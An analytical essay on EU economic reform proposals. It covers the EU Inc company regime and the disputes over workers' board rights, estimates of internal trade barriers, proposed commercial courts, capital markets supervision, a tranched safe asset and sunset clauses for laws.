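### Who should be allowed in

The usual objection to a narrow regime is that nobody can define an innovative company. Garicano and Malmendier accept this, citing the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Reinhilde Veugelers, who argued in 2025 that even predictable tests, such as minimum research spending or patents, miss many of the firms a regime should help. Facebook had no patents when it launched, and Amazon waited three years to file its first. Garicano and Malmendier therefore prefer tests based on funding and cross-border activity.

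The Commission has recommended its own definition of an innovative company. A company qualifies if its research and development spending was at least 10% of its operating costs, or 5% of its sales, in one of the last three years. It also qualifies if it is developing something new that carries a risk of technological or industrial failure. An innovative start-up must also be under ten years old and have fewer than 100 employees and less than €10 million in turnover or assets. A young Facebook would qualify under the second test, but someone would have to judge whether a company's work is new and risky enough.

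Most of those the Commission consulted wanted EU Inc to be open to all companies. They pointed to the difficulty of defining eligibility, the paperwork needed to prove it, and the complications when a company no longer qualifies. A widely used form should also become familiar to banks, lawyers and courts sooner, which would help reassure foreign investors.

As a compromise, the Commission's proposal opens the company form to everyone but reserves the simplified insolvency procedure for innovative start-ups. This seems better than restricting the form, because a founder can register on the first day without proving that the company is innovative, and a company that outgrows the definition loses only the simplified procedure and keeps its legal form.

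### Parliament, the Council and workers' rights

Neither Parliament nor the Council has narrowed eligibility in the way Garicano and Malmendier wanted. Parliament's resolution of January 2026, which passed by 492 votes to 144, asked for a regime open to all unlisted limited liability companies, innovative or not. Repasi's draft report of June would exclude seven activities, which the law firm Loyens & Loeff lists as construction, cleaning, hospitality, road freight, residential care, meat processing, and investigation and security services. Repasi considers these sectors unlikely to innovate and prone to evading labour law. His draft would admit an old software company but exclude a fast-growing hotel start-up.

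The Council adopted its position on 23 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026), the Council kept the 48-hour and €100 limits but dropped the central register and the insolvency chapter. It also restricted the tax rules for stock options to companies with fewer than 750 employees and at most €150 million in turnover.

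These changes are a small test of whether covering fewer firms achieves more. Governments accepted a common tax rule for stock options once large companies could not use it, which supports the idea. But they removed the insolvency chapter's simplified procedure, even though it was already only for innovative start-ups. Limiting the number of firms seems to help when governments worry about the scale of a change, but not when they object to the EU acting on the subject at all.

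Workers' rights have been the most contentious issue. In Germany, employees elect up to half the supervisory board of a large company. Under the Council's text, such rights would generally depend on where a company has its registered office, and governments could choose whether to apply a safeguard for companies that reach another country's participation threshold. A firm could therefore register in a country with weaker rules and employ most of its staff in Germany. Esther Lynch, head of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), called this "a loophole factory for multinationals". ETUC's *European Parliament recognises risks of 28th Company Regime* (2026) claims that over 67% of existing SEs are empty shells used to get around governance rules and worker protections. Some empty companies exist only to hold shares, so being empty does not prove evasion, but companies can use the route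 the unions describe.

The European Commission replies that EU Inc will respect labour law and employees' rights to board seats. This addresses concerns about employment contracts more than concerns about boards, where the dispute is over which country's rules apply. The employers' federation BusinessEurope argues that extra participation rules are unnecessary and would change the proposal's legal basis and delay it. Companies can already use the loophole of registering in one member state and working mainly in another, but EU Inc would make this cheaper.

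Repasi would tie participation rights to where employees work, with the highest level of protection applying when they work in several countries. That would deal with the unions' complaint, but it could also complicate expansion from Lisbon to Berlin, which EU Inc is supposed to simplify.

A regime for young companies would avoid much of this dispute, because few of them employ enough people for board rights to apply. The unions' research institute considers the 28th regime unnecessary but has asked for precise eligibility criteria if the EU goes ahead. Its aim is to protect labour law, whereas Garicano and Malmendier would use a narrow regime partly to replace some national labour rules for founders and key employees.

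EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026. In late October the proposal was still awaiting a decision by Parliament's legal affairs committee, so trilogues could not yet begin. Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026) reported that lawmakers could not agree on how to close the loopholes. Parliament had tentatively scheduled a plenary session for 12 November, but Euronews thought adoption within the year would be difficult.

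## Opening the single market, joining capital markets and changing how the EU makes law

The paint maker AkzoNobel keeps separate stocks of the same paint for France, Spain and Italy because each country wants its own recycling mark on the tin, and a one-litre tin is too small for all of them. A European company form would not help, because product rules are the obstacle. Garicano (2025), in *The Myth of the Single Market*, collects such cases to argue that the EU has no real single market. He opens with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that barriers inside the EU equal a tariff of 45% on goods and 110% on services. The IMF (2025) itself gives 44% for manufactured goods, the figure that Garicano, Holmström and Petit use in *The Constitution of Innovation*.

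### What a 44% tariff means

Economists infer this tariff, which nobody actually charges, from a gravity model. The model predicts trade between two places from the size of their economies and the distance between them, with allowances for things like a common language. Trade across borders falls short of comparable trade within a country, and economists calculate the tariff that would cause the same shortfall.

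The answer depends on how strongly buyers react to prices. The IMF's *Making European Reforms a Success on the Ground* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 5, meaning that a 1% rise in cost cuts trade by about 5%, and estimates a tariff equivalent of 40% for goods. Together, these figures imply that trade between member states is a little under a fifth of comparable trade within them, since 1.4 to the power of 5 is 5.4. *What is the untapped potential of the EU Single Market?* (Bernasconi, Cordemans and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Central Bank (ECB), uses an elasticity of 7.8 for services. With that value, the same shortfall in goods trade would imply a tariff of 24%.

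A bigger problem is that the shortfall includes everything the model leaves out. Bini Smaghi (2025), in *Europe's Internal Tariffs*, points out that Italians and the French mostly drink their own countries' wine, which the model counts as a barrier. The blogger glozematrix, in *Claims about the EU's internal trade barriers are overblown*, found that the services average includes about 190% for real estate, although most people want to live near their families and jobs regardless of the law. The IMF researchers called their figures upper bounds, but Garicano omits this caveat.

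Bernasconi and colleagues estimate barriers of 67% for goods and 95% for services, and report that other estimates for goods range from 8% to 60%. The economists Keith Head and Thierry Mayer, who produced the lowest estimate, concluded in 2021 that trade in goods among the 15 older members was about as integrated as trade among American states. The IMF has since applied its model to American states and found barriers of 26% there, against 40% in the EU. This 14-point gap is a better guide to what reform could remove than the full 40%, because Americans also buy local goods for reasons unrelated to law. The IMF estimates that closing the gap would raise EU productivity by 5.7%.

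Bernasconi and colleagues more cautiously estimate that if every member state traded with the others as easily as the Netherlands does, costs would fall by 8 points for goods and 9 for services, and welfare would rise by 1.3% and 1.8% respectively. This is a low target, since Dutch firms face barriers too. Garicano's claim that Europe's internal barriers are higher than Trump's tariffs therefore doesn't hold up, but gains of a few per cent of income would still be large for a change in trade rules.

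### A French trader in Italy

Garicano and colleagues give the example of a French trader whose goods are illegally blocked by Italian regulations. The trader can complain to the Commission, which may or may not act. In the year to December 2024, the Commission opened 173 single-market cases, about a quarter of the number it handled a decade earlier. According to Garicano, the average case lasts 45.8 months, and governments then take another 61.3 months on average to comply with a court ruling. At those averages, the process would take almost nine years, and the trader would get no compensation.

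The trader could instead sue in Italy, where judges may know little EU law. It could also break the Italian rules and hope the resulting case reaches the EU's Court of Justice. Or it could give up, as many small firms do.

Garicano and colleagues would let the trader sue Italy in one of five new Specialised Commercial Courts. The court would hear the case in English and rule within 180 days. If the trader won, the court could order Italy to admit the goods and pay for lost profits, and other countries could no longer enforce similar rules. Italy could appeal to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, but only on points of law, not on the facts. Damages would matter most, because governments that block imports currently lose little by dragging out a case.

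Some cases would be hard to decide within 180 days. In 2004 Denmark blocked 18 Kellogg's cereals and bars, saying that their added vitamins and minerals could be toxic to children and pregnant women. The Court of Justice had ruled against Denmark a year earlier, but had left room for bans on public health grounds. In a case like this, a commercial court would still have to weigh the medical evidence. Rulings would also apply across the EU, so if Spain had a rule like Italy's for a different reason, it would lose the rule without having defended it. Other governments could have a right to join the case, but that would slow it down.

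The legal basis would be Article 257 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. It lets Parliament and the Council use ordinary legislation to create specialised courts attached to the General Court, so no single government has a veto. It allows appeals on points of law only. The EU has created one such court, for disputes with its own staff, but later abolished it while doubling the number of General Court judges. Garicano and colleagues suspect that the Court of Justice was protecting its power.

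They say that their programme needs no new treaty, but this is doubtful for the courts they propose. Article 257 lets the EU set up a new court, but it does not obviously let a company sue a member state there. The treaties allow the Commission or another government to take a member state to the EU's courts for breaking EU law, and leave private claims against that state to national judges. In his May post Garicano had asked only that the Commission go back to enforcing the rules, which needs no treaty change.

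### Fewer EU laws, with more force

Garicano and colleagues also want fewer conflicting rules for traders to dispute. They would have the EU pass regulations instead of directives wherever the treaties permit, because governments often add their own requirements to directives. Garicano cites a 2016 study of EU securities rules by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, which found that countries diverged more after harmonisation. He takes this to mean that the rules diverged, but the study measured effects on capital markets, so the divergence may instead reflect better enforcement of the new rules in some countries than in others.

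EU regulations can also be applied differently from country to country. The GDPR is a regulation, but in 2022 the Austrian, French and Italian data protection authorities each ruled against websites' use of Google Analytics, while it remained legal elsewhere.

Under another proposed reform, "field pre-emption", all national, regional and local rules on a subject would cease to apply once the EU had passed a single-market law on it. A French bank in Belgium would no longer have to satisfy French, Belgian and European supervisors at once. AkzoNobel would no longer need three recycling marks on its tins once the EU had a rule on recycling labels.

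Lawyers would argue over where each field ends. France might say that its recycling mark belongs to waste policy, so an EU law on packaging does not override it. The treaties are also an obstacle, because Article 114, the basis of much single-market law, lets a government keep a stricter rule to protect health or the environment if the Commission approves, and an ordinary regulation cannot remove that right.

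Garicano and colleagues want genuine mutual recognition where the EU has not legislated. The principle dates from 1979, when the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, for having too little alcohol. But governments may still refuse a product if they can show a good reason, and in practice the trader has to challenge the refusal. Under the reform, a product considered safe enough to sell in Lisbon could also be sold in Berlin, and the new courts would quickly strike down unjustified refusals.

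The plan therefore combines a smaller EU agenda with stronger EU law. The two are compatible if the EU sets a single rule on a few subjects and member states recognise each other's rules on the rest, but it is hard to keep the list of subjects short. Garicano and colleagues say that the energy use of household appliances is not a single-market issue. Suppose Germany requires efficient washing machines and Portugal does not. With genuine mutual recognition, German shops could sell the less efficient Portuguese machines, so the German rule would burden only German manufacturers. Germany would then have a strong reason to ask Brussels for a common standard, which is the kind of law the plan is meant to prevent.

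This is also the main objection on grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. A country would formally keep the right to make its own product rules, but those rules would lose much of their effect. IEP Bocconi's *Who's to Blame for the EU's "Internal Tariffs"?* argues that member states put up the barriers themselves, partly to protect domestic businesses. If so, the reforms need the votes of the governments that benefit from the barriers.

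### What keeps European savings from European start-ups

In *How to build a Capital Markets Union*, published by Silicon Continent in May 2025, Luis Garicano makes a similar complaint about investment. European households save about 15% of their income, nearly twice the American rate, but leave €11 trillion in bank deposits. A start-up in Spain has to follow three sets of national rules to raise money from a German pension fund and a Dutch family office.

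Banks also control much of what savers can buy. In Spain they distribute 78% of funds through their own channels, and fund companies pay them for the most prominent placement, so savers seldom see cheap index funds. Garicano thinks governments protect the banks because finance ministers want large domestic lenders they can call on in a crisis.

Garicano proposes a way round the national rules, modelled on the American law of 1996 that freed private share sales from state regulation. Start-ups could opt into an EU code of company, securities and insolvency law, the broadest version of the 28th regime, while national supervisors kept control of domestic offers. This would help the Spanish start-up, but it would do little to loosen the banks' hold on savings, since a saver in Madrid would still buy the same funds at the same branch. Garicano says a successful reform must both integrate national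 markets and move savings out of the banks' hands.

The likely effect on start-ups is also modest. The IMF found that fewer than 20% of venture investors in EU start-ups come from another member state, while half of the investors in American start-ups come from another US state. It estimates that harmonising legal systems would raise venture capital flows between EU countries by 13% and removing withholding taxes on dividends would raise them by 20%. Together, the two changes would increase the number of deals a year by about 6%. The estimates are rough because the IMF used shared legal traditions as a stand-in for a common code. But they suggest that tax, which Garicano's code does not cover, matters at least as much as law. He mentions easier withholding-tax refunds only as one of the Commission's incremental measures.

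### Who should supervise the markets

Draghi wants a single EU regulator for securities markets. Garicano criticised the Commission's March 2025 plan for keeping 27 national supervisors, although his optional code would keep them too.

On 4 December 2025 the Commission went further with its market integration and supervision package. Albuquerque said in *Remarks by Commissioner Albuquerque on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* that it covered around 18 laws. The package would have the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervise crypto-asset firms and the most significant market infrastructure. Luxembourg's finance minister, Gilles Roth, objected that centralised supervision would add complexity and cost, and said it "will not unlock the capital we need", according to Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from EU countries to plan for enhanced market supervision*.

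Finance ministers agreed on a weaker version on 9 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026), ESMA would take over supervision of the most significant cross-border trading venues, major securities depositories and central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers in case one of them fails to pay). But El Español's *El Ecofin descafeína la supervisión centralizada de los mercados de capitales* (2026) reported that the German and Spanish exchange operators, Deutsche Börse and BME, had avoided ESMA supervision. Albuquerque warned that the deal would not reduce fragmentation as intended. The Irish finance minister, Simon Harris, called it the "biggest move in decades" in The Irish Times' *EU governments agree on long-stalled capital markets reform* (2026). Both could be right, because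 little had changed before. Even Luxembourg accepted the compromise, according to Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026).

The governments had aimed to reach a final agreement by the end of 2026. But the timetable Roux (2026) reported in February, in *Market integration proposal committee vote in European Parliament due in December*, leaves hardly any time for trilogues before then.

It is also unclear how much a start-up would gain from a change of supervisor. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) accepts that fragmentation raises costs but argues that merging exchanges or creating a single regulator will not by itself produce €100 million investments in new technology. The Spanish start-up needs a German pension fund that is willing and legally able to invest in it, and moving a clearing house to another supervisor does not provide one.

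### A safe asset without joint debt

Investors who want a very safe asset in dollars can buy US Treasury bonds, a market of about $30 trillion. The nearest European equivalent is German government debt, at only €2.5 trillion, according to Blanchard and Ubide's *Now is the time for Eurobonds*. A common European bond would fill the gap, but northern governments have long refused to guarantee other countries' debts. In *The €5 Trillion Question* (Silicon Continent, July 2025), Luis Garicano revives a plan he and other economists devised in 2011 to create a safe asset without such a guarantee.

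An intermediary would buy government bonds from every euro country, in proportion to the size of its economy, and sell two kinds of security backed by them. For every €100 of bonds, it might sell €70 of senior securities and €30 of junior ones. If a country that made up a tenth of the portfolio defaulted and repaid half of what it owed, the portfolio would lose €5. Junior investors would bear the whole loss, and senior investors would lose nothing unless total losses exceeded €30.

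Regulators would then treat only the senior securities as risk-free, and no longer each government's bonds. This would give banks a reason to swap their own country's debt for the senior securities. Those swaps would weaken the "doom loop", in which a government in trouble drags down the banks that hold its bonds and then has to rescue them.

The Commission drafted a law for this in 2018, so the claim that it needs no treaty change is credible. The Council did not pass the bill. Garicano blames national treasuries, which want to keep their power to press domestic banks to buy their bonds. He hopes that doubts about American debt will change minds, but the treasuries still have the same reason to object.

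To create the €5 trillion of senior securities Garicano has in mind, with a 30% buffer, the intermediary would need to buy about €7 trillion of government bonds and find buyers for some €2 trillion of junior securities. He does not say who would buy them, and demand would probably disappear in a crisis, when banks most need new safe assets. In a footnote he concedes that nobody has fully worked out how the intermediary would decide whether to accept a defaulting government's offer to exchange its debt. This is a serious gap because, at that scale, the intermediary would be among the largest creditors of every euro government.

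Garicano prefers his plan to one by Olivier Blanchard and Ángel Ubide, in which each country would pledge part of its VAT revenue to back €5 trillion of common "blue bonds". He objects that a future parliament could take the revenue back. The blue bonds would also rank ahead of existing national bonds, whose owners might sue because governments had promised to treat creditors equally. His plan avoids that problem because the ranking applies only among investors in the new securities.

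Draghi wants the EU to borrow jointly to fund investment. Bini Smaghi objects, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, that this would take decades to produce a debt market comparable with America's. Draghi's proposal would add about €250 billion a year to less than €1 trillion of existing EU debt, so the total would take at least sixteen years to reach even €5 trillion. The market under Garicano's plan could grow faster because the plan repackages existing debt, but for the same reason it would not pay for any of the investment Draghi wants.

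### Laws that expire unless lawmakers renew them

Most EU laws contain a review clause, which requires the Commission to report on how the law is working, but the law continues whatever the report finds. Garicano and colleagues would replace these with sunset clauses, so that a law would end on a set date unless there was evidence of a market failure that still required it. They give the example of telecoms regulators, which governments created to open up monopolies. These regulators were supposed to hand their powers to competition authorities afterwards, but decades later the EU still has both.

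Sunset clauses would directly address the bias towards new rules, because a law's supporters would have to win approval for it again before it expired. Parliament and the Council can already put an expiry date in a law, so this reform needs no treaty change. But it would shift power in the Council, because a minority large enough to block renewal could end a law, which now takes a majority.

Sunset clauses also fit poorly with the rest of the programme. If a regulation that replaced 27 national rules expires, companies face either no rule or 27 new ones. A founder who chose the 28th regime would want to know what happens to the company if the regime lapses. Garicano and colleagues would apply expiry dates both to reporting duties and to laws on which firms base their contracts and investments. Expiry makes sense for reporting duties, which firms can simply stop performing, but much less for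 those laws.

They also want better evidence before a law passes. The Commission has to estimate the costs and benefits of its drafts, but Parliament and the Council can rewrite a draft without checking what their changes would cost. A 2016 agreement between the institutions asks them to assess substantial amendments, but only when they consider it appropriate. Under the proposal, Parliament and the Council would each have to set up an independent team of experts to publish a short report on any amendment that altered a law's purpose, key terms or costs. Negotiators could not close a deal until they had the report. Lawmakers would have needed one for the rules on general-purpose models that they added to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

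Such a report would probably not have stopped those rules, since nobody knew in 2023 what they would cost or prevent, but lawmakers would at least have had to admit this in public. Compliance costs are also easier to count than benefits such as less discrimination, so the reports could make weaker rules look better even where stronger ones are worth having. Garicano and colleagues say that if the reports slow down a system that produced 13,000 legal acts between 2019 and 2024, "so much the better". But they would also slow down amendments to the omnibus bills, which are supposed to cut rules.
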